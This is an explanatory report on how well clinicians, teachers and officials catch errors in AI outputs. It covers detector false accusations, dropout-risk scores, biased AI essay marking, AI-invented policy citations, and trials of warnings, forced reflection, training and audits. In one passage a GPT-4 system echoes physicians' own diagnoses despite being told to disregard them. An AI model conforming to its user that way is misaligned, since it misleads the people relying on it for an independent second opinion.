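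| False-positive rate | Honest essays flagged, out of 9,000 | Share of all flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10% |
| 5% | 450 | 36% |
| 61% | 5,490 | 87% |

In a 2023 experiment, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but very few essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors of that time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the rate fell to about 12%.

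The 61% should not be used as a current error rate, because the sample was small, Turnitin's detector wasn't among the seven, and later work has been more favourable to detectors. In 2024, researchers at the American testing company ETS built detectors for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found no bias against non-native speakers. But they had developed their detectors on the same kind of essay, an advantage a general detector lacks when it is used on a nursing assignment. A university would need to test its detector on work that its own students, including non-native speakers, had certainly written themselves.

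The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* defends the detector by saying that much of the criticism concerns poor-quality free online tools. It adds that a high score does not automatically lead to an allegation. This policy is reasonable if staff look for other evidence before they accuse anyone. UMSU, the university's student union, describes a hearing that lasted about five minutes, in which a student was asked only whether there was any reason the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The student was told at the hearing that the technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation the following week. If that account is complete, the university had little reason to hold a hearing.

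### The Australian Catholic University cases

Turnitin warns universities not to act against a student on the basis of an AI score alone. An investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), found documents indicating that Australian Catholic University had regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. One paramedic student's report attributed 84% of an essay to AI. When the student asked for further evidence, the university sent the same essay without the highlighting.

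The university asked some students for handwritten notes and internet search histories to prove their innocence. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript showed "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate position.

Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, told the ABC that the university immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's AI detector. This is hard to reconcile with the documents and the students' accounts. Perhaps staff dismissed such cases as soon as they reviewed them, but only after the students had waited for months. The university no longer asks for search histories, and it dropped the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it.

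It is unclear how many students the university wrongly accused. The ABC saw internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Broadley called these figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

These figures are consistent only if few AI referrals ended in a confirmed breach. The ABC's numbers imply that about 5,400 referrals concerned AI and 600 concerned something else. If all 600 of the others led to confirmed breaches, and these made up half of all confirmed breaches, AI accounted for at most another 600, or about one AI referral in nine. This assumes that each referral led to at most one breach and stayed in its original category. Many of the remaining AI referrals may have ended in a warning or remained open.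 If the confirmed share was higher than this, Broadley is right and the ABC's figures are too high.

Even the share of cases dismissed would not give the detector's error rate. A university can dismiss a case for lack of evidence when the student did cheat, and an innocent student may accept a penalty to avoid months of uncertainty. The paramedic student described this pressure, saying that a student who might have to repeat a unit will do whatever the university asks.

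Universities have good reason to want a working detector, since some students submit AI text as their own and may qualify as nurses or paramedics without learning what they need. A detector's score can also prompt a useful conversation. But the university's confirmed breaches included invented references, which staff can identify without a detector by looking them up.

### Scores that predict who will drop out

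A dropout score can do less visible harm by leading a school to help the wrong students. Wisconsin's education department ran one of the best-studied systems, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), from 2012 to 2023. DEWS scored students in the middle grades from 0 to 100 on their chance of finishing high school on time, based on attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results and other data. High-school counsellors mainly used the scores to decide which new students to look at first.

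The system turned each score into a label by comparing it with a cut-off of 78.5, allowing for a margin of error of about 3 points:

high risk: score + margin < 78.5

low risk: score − margin > 78.5

Everyone in between was at moderate risk. In *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction advised schools to combine the score with more recent local information and called it a "starting point for inquiry".

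Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the labels with what happened to about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, as did 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The system labelled about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate, so these percentages imply roughly the following:

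| Label | Pupils, out of 1,000 | Did not graduate on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 60 | 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | 25 |

The positive predictive value of a high-risk label was therefore about 30%. More than a third of the pupils who did not graduate on time (25 of 68) had a low-risk label, because the low-risk group was so large. A counsellor who looked only at high-risk pupils would make an omission error by missing them. Wisconsin's overall graduation rate was about 90%, so the table leaves out some pupils who did not graduate, perhaps because they had no score.

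Some pupils labelled high-risk graduate because the label led their school to give them help, such as a tutor. Counting these pupils as false alarms makes the predictions look less accurate than they were.

The department explained that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils had graduated on time, but Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were too pessimistic, especially for white pupils. A white pupil with a score of about 35 and a non-white pupil with a score of about 60 both had roughly an 80% chance of graduating. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore put the white pupil ahead of a non-white pupil at equal risk. A counsellor could not detect this by checking one pupil's attendance and grades, because all the data behind both scores could be correct.

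### Whether the label changed anything

To find out whether a high-risk label helped pupils, Perdomo and colleagues compared those just on either side of the cut-off. With a margin of 3 points, a pupil with a score of 75.4 was at high risk and one with 75.6 was at moderate risk. Two such pupils are practically identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at that point is probably due to the label:

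effect of the label = graduation rate just below the cut-off − graduation rate just above it

The estimate was 4.8 percentage points in favour of the high-risk label, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. A 5-point increase would be a substantial benefit from a label, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimate for a moderate-risk label compared with a low-risk one was 2.2 points and was even less certain.

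This method measures the effect only near the cut-off, so it can't show how the system affected a pupil with a score of 20. The measured effect also depends on what schools did with the labels. The analysis included every district that logged on at least once a year, which a district could do without giving any pupil extra help. The department told schools to act on high-risk labels first and offered training. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. It is therefore unclear whether counsellors trusted the labels too much, ignored them, or used them well but had no tutors to offer.

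Randomised trials elsewhere found modest benefits. In one trial of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, early-warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the same research also found a reduction in course failure. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results to the first.

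Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. Adding personal data to data on a pupil's school and district only slightly improved predictions of who would drop out. Five schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts in Wisconsin. The researchers argue that the state could help as many pupils by directing money to struggling schools, which would be cheaper and easier to explain. They warn that this may not hold in places unlike Wisconsin. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores in October 2023, saying that it wanted to explore tools that better met current needs.

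### Bias in AI essay scores

AI marking can also treat groups of students differently even when no single mark looks obviously wrong. In 2024, ETS researchers had GPT-4o score more than 13,000 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. On a six-point scale, its scores averaged about 0.9 points lower than human raters' scores overall, but about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students. The researchers did not know why. GPT-4o may have given too few high marks, which would lower Asian American students' scores the most because the human raters had scored them highest.

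The software offers faster marking and feedback, and a teacher is supposed to review its scores. But no teacher could spot an extra loss of about 0.2 points in a single essay, since two careful human raters may differ by a whole point. Detecting it takes hundreds of essays with independent human marks. The general harshness is easier to see, although the Greek marking experiment suggests that teachers would correct only part of it. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so a school would have to test the model it uses.

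There is less public evidence of mistakes in AI-written special-education plans, even though 15% of the special-education teachers in the CDT survey had used AI to write an entire plan. The plans are confidential, so reporters can't check them for mistakes as they can a published policy. The lack of well-known cases is therefore only weak evidence that teachers catch the errors.

### Invented references in education policy

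In 2024, Alaska's education department published a draft resolution on restricting mobile phones in schools. Juneau Empire's *False citations show Alaska education official relied on generative AI* (2024) reports that four of the draft's six citations were to studies that did not exist. The journals were real, but the web addresses led to other articles. One led to an article called "Sexualized Behaviors on Facebook", so anyone who clicked on that link would have seen the problem.

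A department spokesperson first called the false sources "placeholders". Deena Bishop, the state's education commissioner, later said she had used generative AI to create the citations for a first draft, noticed her error before the state education board met, and sent its members the correct citations. But the version she said the board voted on still cited an invented 2019 study as evidence that students in schools with phone restrictions had less stress and higher achievement. The new link led to a real study of mental health that did not look at achievement.

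The department had replaced some references without checking whether the new ones supported the text. Bishop said the mistakes had caused no discernible harm. The board might well have adopted the resolution with accurate citations, since other research supports limits on phones, but its members could not have known that from the document they had.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had a similar problem with a much larger document, its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and higher education that took 18 months and cost $755,000. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025) announced the final report on 28 August. According to Price (2025), in *Canada*, the public broadcaster CBC reported two weeks later that at least 15 of the report's citations were to documents that did not exist.

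One of the nonexistent sources cited in the education plan was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games*. According to Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025), the film was a made-up example in the University of Victoria's style guide, which used it to show students how to format a citation. Someone who searched for the title could have found the style guide and taken it as confirmation that the film existed. A checker would have had to search the catalogue of the National Film Board, the film's supposed producer, to find out that it did not.

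VOCM (2025) reports that Bernard Davis, then the education minister, told reporters AI had "absolutely not" played a part. Months later, under a new government, the department called the references "generated by AI" and unacceptable, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The two professors who led the work said they could only assume the errors arose within government. It remains unclear who added the references, and therefore who should have checked them.

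Davis also argued that only 15 of about 450 sources, or roughly 3%, were false, and that they had not affected the recommendations. But those 15 were the ones journalists had found, so the true number could be higher. And if the recommendations did not depend on those sources, readers could not tell what evidence supported the recommendations. The government took the report off its website and hired a research and editing firm to check every reference.

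## Trials of ways to make professionals check

Newfoundland and Labrador could pay a firm to check every reference in one report, but no clinic or school can pay for a check of every clinical note or student's mark. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to get people to check the AI outputs they use, such as warnings, better explanations, training and changes to the order of work.

A measure that makes people more suspicious can also lead them to overturn correct outputs. This matters more with a tool that is usually accurate than in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong. To judge a measure, a clinic needs to know how people responded to both correct and incorrect advice, and how much time the measure took.

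### Warnings about reliability

The best evidence for a warning comes from the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, which gave six vignettes to 72 physicians trained in using AI. For each vignette, the physicians could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. With each recommendation, a randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of that recommendation, which was shown as a number and a red, orange or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

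The trial's registration explains how the rating works. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each state how confident they are in the recommendation, and the software averages their answers:

average confidence = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3

The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above the benchmark but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark is 80% and the models give 95%, 80% and 50%, the average is 75% and the light is red. If the third model gave 70% instead, the average would be about 82% and the light would be orange.

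Green lights should be rare, because a single model's confidence rating of 99% is enough to prevent one. The physician will therefore mostly see red or orange, and the cut-off between them compares the models' average confidence rating with ChatGPT's accuracy on test questions, which is a different measure. If the models' ratings are usually 95%, few bad recommendations will get a red light.

The rating also fails when the models share an error. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of approving a certain wrong recommendation. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all go wrong for the same reason, they will approve it 20% of the time, and three models are no better than one. All three read the same case description, so if a patient's notes leave out a manic episode from ten years ago, each may confidently approve a diagnosis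 of depression. GPT-5.1 also wrote the recommendations, so it was partly rating its own work. The rating can help a physician decide where to look harder, but it can't supply history missing from the notes, which a call to the patient's wife might.

The rating may work less well in practice than it did in the trial. The researchers had planted the errors, and another model can often spot a planted error by comparing the recommendation with the case. A mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own is more likely to be one that other models would make too.

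It is unclear whether the gain came from the cases with wrong advice. The registered aim was to improve scores on those cases, but the abstract reports a single difference between the groups. If that difference covers all six vignettes and the groups did equally well on the three sound recommendations, the warning was worth about 15 points on the flawed ones. But an average close to 7.6 could also arise if physicians gained 20 points on flawed recommendations and lost 5 on sound ones. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the same reactions would make physicians worse:

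change in score = (0.05 × 20) − (0.95 × 5) = −3.75 points

The 20 and 5 are invented to illustrate why a clinic should ask for the two results separately before buying such a warning.

The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The light seems the more likely cause, because Skitka's students followed their flight aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it was fallible. A red light also singles out a particular output, while a general statement about accuracy applies equally to all of them.

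An experiment on hiring also casts doubt on general warnings. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. The researchers planted three errors per job, so that the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

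One group read that similar systems had made errors and was told to check all relevant information before deciding. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. But it did not choose significantly better applicants. On average, it picked 4.39 of the five suitable candidates for the first job, compared with 4.10 in the control group, and 4.39 for the second job, compared with 4.46. The task was easy, so there was little room to improve.

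The warned participants did think they had done better, rating their decisions 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 in the control group. A clinic that asked its staff whether a warning had improved their decisions could get an equally misleading answer.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

People who form their own view first may be less prone to anchoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this order of work in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 American physicians an hour to diagnose up to six vignettes with help from a specially instructed version of GPT-4.

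In one group, 27 physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and then kept or revised those answers. The system could also show each physician a table of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

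| Way of working | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then own answer | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 3.0 points higher overall, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient. They also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds compared with 688. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions raised the 688 figure to 723.

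This result is weak evidence against forming one's own view first, because the trial was not designed to test whether physicians catch errors. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored well above the unaided physicians. When a tool is that much better than its users, any arrangement that makes them rely on it more will probably raise their scores, even if it also makes them less likely to notice its mistakes.

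There were some signs of harm. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in 12, usually by a single point. Everett and colleagues could count these losses only because the physicians had written down an answer beforehand. They had no way to know how many correct diagnoses the other group would have reached without the AI. Some of the 52 gains may have come from looking at the case a second time.

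Physicians who answered first also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, and in 3% when the AI had. The system had instructions to disregard the physician's answers. A psychiatrist who wants a second opinion should write down her diagnosis but not show it to the model, because seeing it may be part of the reason the model agrees.

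People who first make their own judgement may still change it to match an AI's. Rosbach and colleagues found that in 560 assessments with AI, pathology experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% tumour-cell cut-off 67 times. They corrected a wrong judgement in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right one in 38. Every expert had judged the images alone first, so the study can't show whether the AI would have misled them more often if they hadn't.

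Writing down a mark first adds little work for a teacher, because she has to read the essay anyway. But a therapist who first writes her own session note no longer needs the AI scribe. She could instead jot down the few facts that matter most, such as medication and suicidal thoughts, before opening the draft. Neither Everett's trial nor Rosbach's tested this.

### Reasons and explanations

The format of an explanation seems to matter a lot. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step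 reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list. The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's. It gives a range where the figure depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

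| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% of cases | 25% to 31% | 81% to 90% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 65% of cases | 63% to 80% | 75% to 88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% of cases | 30% | 91% to 94% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the full reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any reasoning. They did better mainly because they accepted more right diagnoses and because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step.

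The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from GPT-4's accuracy, with mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, but it did have one when they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right. GPT-4 made only four errors in the step-by-step format, so the 30% depends heavily on those four cases.

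The high figures for the list are surprising because doctors routinely list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have made different errors in different formats, including some in the list that radiologists would have made themselves.

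An explanation can persuade people without helping them verify the AI's output. The short lists of features in Jacobs's antidepressant experiment were probably of this kind. A tool that suggested depression would help a psychiatrist more if it also showed that the file contained no records from before 2019, because she could then ask for them.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. This suggests that the effort saved by checking can predict which explanations will help. If a marking tool claims that an essay never mentions a required source and highlights where it should appear, the teacher can check the claim in seconds. But if the tool writes a paragraph on why the argument is weak, she has to assess the argument herself, which is most of the work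 of marking.

The explanation may also be wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

A newer approach lets physicians inspect what the AI did. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a model that used outside tools, and showed its use of them, with a version that only reasoned. Physicians made fewer reliance errors (trusting a wrong output or distrusting a right one) with the tool-using model. In 50 cases they rejected its reasoning as circular or invented, and in 49 of those they then rejected its final answer.

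So physicians do act on a flaw once they see it. The lower error count is harder to interpret, because a more accurate tool reduces reliance errors even if its users are no better at judging it. Someone who accepts every output makes 30 such errors per 100 with a tool that is right 70% of the time, and 10 with one that is right 90% of the time.

### Forced reflection

If people don't examine explanations, software can make them stop and think. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive response at the moment of decision. Doctors used such steps before AI, for example by ruling out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

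Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They analysed answers from 199 members of the public recruited online. Each participant saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the pictures it misidentified the ingredient to remove.

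The researchers tested three kinds of forced reflection. In one, participants saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button. In another, they had to answer first and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the researchers claimed in a message that the AI was processing the image. The three did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them and compared them with designs that showed the suggestion and explanation at once.

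| Correct choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection recovered 19 of the 41 points that people lost to wrong advice, which is a substantial effect for such small changes. People still did much worse than those who had never seen the advice. They also gained almost nothing overall, which suggests that they made less use of right advice. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much less:

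accuracy when the AI was right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when it was wrong) / 0.75

This comes to about 72% when people saw the suggestion at once and 67% with forced reflection. If people reacted the same way to other tools, forced reflection would help only when a tool was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a tool that was right 95% of the time, forced reflection would lower accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. This estimate depends on small differences between averages, so the true drop could be larger or close to zero.

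A plausible reason for this drawback is that people who have to ask for advice sometimes won't, and people who have already answered may defend their answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which people made better decisions when the AI's recommendation came second.

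Later studies have produced mixed results. *AI Watchdog* describes the one closest to psychiatry, an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI recommendations biased those decisions, and three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce the bias. The paper does not give the participants' profession, so the result may not apply to clinicians.

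*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easy. Anyone can trace a proposed path and add up its length, so hiding part of the explanation makes the check harder.

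Researchers often say that users dislike forced reflection, though the average difference was modest in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Participants did better against wrong advice with the designs they trusted and preferred less. On a five-point scale, they rated forced reflection 2.95 for complexity, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. The difference in how much they wanted to use the system (3.62 against 3.78) was not significant.

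A few ratings after a 15-minute task are weak evidence of how a teacher would feel after months of waiting. A 30-second delay on each of 30 essays adds 15 minutes. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals may accept such friction when the stakes are high, while people using AI for routine decisions usually abandon systems that demand effort. If so, a clinic could reserve the delay for outputs about drugs or suicide risk. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, also warns that too much interruption can make people perform worse.

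People who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait called need for cognition, may benefit more from forced reflection. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, forced reflection raised the share of correct answers when the suggestion was wrong from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. However, both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient to remove. In an experiment on loan approvals, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in need for cognition. This evidence is too limited to justify selecting or exempting staff by personality.

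### Training

The 20-hour course in Qazi's first trial may have prevented some errors, but it plainly didn't prevent enough of them.

One likely reason is that a course teaches people that a model can be wrong, but not which particular answers are wrong. A physician who knows that models invent facts still has to suspect that the electromyogram mentioned in an answer was invented, and check the case for it. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching people about biases beforehand. Qazi's second trial is consistent with this, because the warnings helped even though both groups had AI training.

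General teaching can also make people reject good advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had high-school students solve mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. Students accepted about half of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it made students ignore more of the right ones. The study tested teenagers on puzzles, not professionals at work, and reading a text is much weaker training than a 20-hour course, but a school that relies on a one-page guide to AI should expect similar results.

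Practice with known errors has a better record, though most of the evidence comes from older automation. Kupfer and colleagues review experiments in simulated industrial control rooms, where people who had seen a system fail during training later relied on it less and checked it more. They suggest that organisations build deliberate errors into their software and point them out whenever staff miss them. A school could train teachers on a set of AI-marked essays that includes several known marking errors, to show them what they tend to overlook. The set should also include plenty of correct marks, or teachers may learn to change everything.

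Medical schools have begun to try something similar. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. Such an exercise can show students how easily a chatbot influences them. It would take a much longer study to establish whether they still check more carefully a year later in a busy clinic.

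### Responsibility and required checks

Employers often try to make staff check carefully by telling them they are responsible for the final decision. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, 32 participants read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings and that they were responsible for the decision. They also expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

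The message made them feel more responsible but did not detectably change what they did. For the first job, they opened an average of 10.5 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They chose 4.16 suitable applicants out of five for the first job and 4.19 for the second, no better than the control group.

Earlier flight-simulator experiments had found that people made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the different result. First, laboratory participants already expect to be evaluated, so the control group may have felt responsible too. Second, other research indicates that people decide better when they have to justify how they reached a decision, but not when they only answer for its outcome. A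 therapist who has to show which statements in a note she compared with the transcript knows what to do next, whereas one who is only told she is liable for mistakes may worry more without checking differently.

Participants who opened more of the detailed information tended to choose better applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. This gives some support to requiring people to look at the evidence, but more conscientious or able participants may have both looked further and chosen better.

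Kupfer's participants could ignore the details completely, so the experiment tested a reminder of responsibility, not a required check. A stricter version would prevent a therapist from signing a note until she had opened the part of the transcript behind each statement about medication or suicide risk. This might work because it puts the evidence in front of her, but she might also open the passages without taking them in, as the factory operators filled in logs without noticing the numbers. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the notes and measuring how many therapists corrected them, how many correct statements they changed and how long they took.

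Simply telling people to verify seems to do little. Kupfer and colleagues note that in Skitka's second flight experiment, students who learned about automation bias did better than students who were only prompted to verify the aid.

### Therapists, teachers and daily practice

None of the trials described above recruited psychotherapists or schoolteachers. Explanations are the measure researchers have tested most directly on related groups, but the results were disappointing both with Jacobs's antidepressant prescribers and with the tutors in Chen and colleagues' study of praise. The planned Greek trial of a short rationale beside an AI's mark would test explanations directly on teachers.

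These trials also took place outside daily practice, in sessions that lasted from minutes to just over an hour. With longer use, a red light may lose its effect after many false alarms, or staff may learn to trust it and stop reading anything marked orange. Two studies took place in the field, the Vanderbilt trial of suicide-risk flags that interrupt doctors and the university course whose teaching assistants marked answers before seeing AI-drafted comments, but neither measured whether people caught the AI's errors.

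| Measure | Population | Effect | Side effect or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy and traffic light (Qazi and colleagues) | 72 physicians with AI training | Scores 7.6 points higher | Possible loss of good advice, not reported separately |
| General warning about errors (Kupfer and colleagues) | 93 people, mostly students, in three groups | More checking, no significantly better choices | Higher opinion of their own decisions |
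| Own answer before the AI's (Everett and colleagues) | 70 physicians | No significant overall difference from AI first | Lower scores on diagnosis and next steps; AI echoed the physician |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | 101 radiologists in four groups | 12.2 points more accurate than without AI | Wrong diagnoses followed about as often as with little or no explanation |
| List of five diagnoses (Spitzer and colleagues) | Same experiment | No significant gain over no AI | Wrong first diagnosis followed 63% to 80% of the time |
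| Forced reflection (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 members of the public | 27% correct instead of 8% when the AI was wrong | No overall gain; more complex to use |
| Forced reflection on violence risk (*AI Watchdog*) | 373 people | No reduction in bias | Not given |
| Partial explanations (*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*) | 264 and 210 people | Less over-reliance than with no explanation | Less protection than a full explanation |
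| 20-hour course (Qazi's first trial) | 44 physicians | Flawed advice still lowered scores; no untrained group | 20 hours per physician |
| Short text about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | High-school students | No significant fall in over-reliance | More right suggestions ignored |
| Reminder of responsibility (Kupfer and colleagues) | Same hiring experiment | No detectable change in checking or choices | None detected |

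## Audits, second readers and the rules on human review

Warnings, explanations and training all leave some errors uncaught, so a clinic or school can check a sample of its staff's work as well as asking them to be careful. Sampling takes much less time than checking everything, and it can show how many errors staff miss. Staff can't report these errors themselves because they didn't notice them.

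### Checks an institution can run

A second reader helps most if she hasn't seen the AI's output. Suppose a teacher and a colleague each miss 40% of wrong marks. If they miss them independently, only 16% get past both, but if they start from the same proposed mark and miss the same errors, 40% get through. Skitka's pairs of students, who shared one flight aid, did no better than students working alone. Exam boards use double marking because even experienced examiners are inconsistent, according to the e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. Double marking suits essays better than therapy notes, because a second reader would have to listen to the session to check the note.

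In a random audit, someone compares a sample of finished work with the recording or the script. On the American economics course, only an expert's independent marking could show that about a quarter of the AI program's errors had probably remained after the assistants' review. The sample has to be random because a supervisor who picks notes that look odd will miss errors that look plausible.

Some organisations have a person check only the answers the AI is unsure about. The e-Assessment Association describes a marking project that did this and reached more than 91% agreement with benchmark marks across tens of thousands of answers. An audit of such a system should include answers the AI was confident about, because nobody else will check them.

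An institution can also plant known errors and count how many its staff catch. Airport security does this with software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. English exam boards slip answers that senior examiners have already marked into an examiner's ordinary pile. Suppose a clinic plants 20 false statements in draft notes and its therapists catch 12, a detection rate *d* of 60%. If they also corrected 30 genuine errors in the same period, the number they missed is roughly:

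errors missed = errors corrected × (1 − d) / d = 30 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 20

This figure is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from 36% to 81%, leaving between 7 and 53 errors missed. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Beck's participants caught spelling errors far more often than conceptual ones, so a clinic that plants misspelt drug names will overestimate how well its staff catch real errors. Before a note enters the patient's record, someone must remove every planted error the therapist missed.

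Logs of accepted and changed outputs cost little, but they have to be combined with an audit to show whether the staff were right. Suppose a clinic audits 200 AI drafts and finds that 190 were right and 10 were wrong. If the log shows that therapists corrected 6 of the wrong drafts and introduced errors into 4 of the right ones, they caught 60% of the errors and wrongly changed about 2% of the correct drafts. Their review reduced the number of wrong notes only from 10 to 8. To calculate this, the clinic has to keep the AI's original drafts as well as the signed notes.

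In a 2020 American survey led by Sigall Bell, about one in five patients who had read their doctors' notes reported a mistake, and about two in five of those considered it serious. The patients judged the mistakes themselves, and most of the notes were written by people rather than AI. Complaints are still a poor measure of the error rate, because a student whose mark is too high is unlikely to object.

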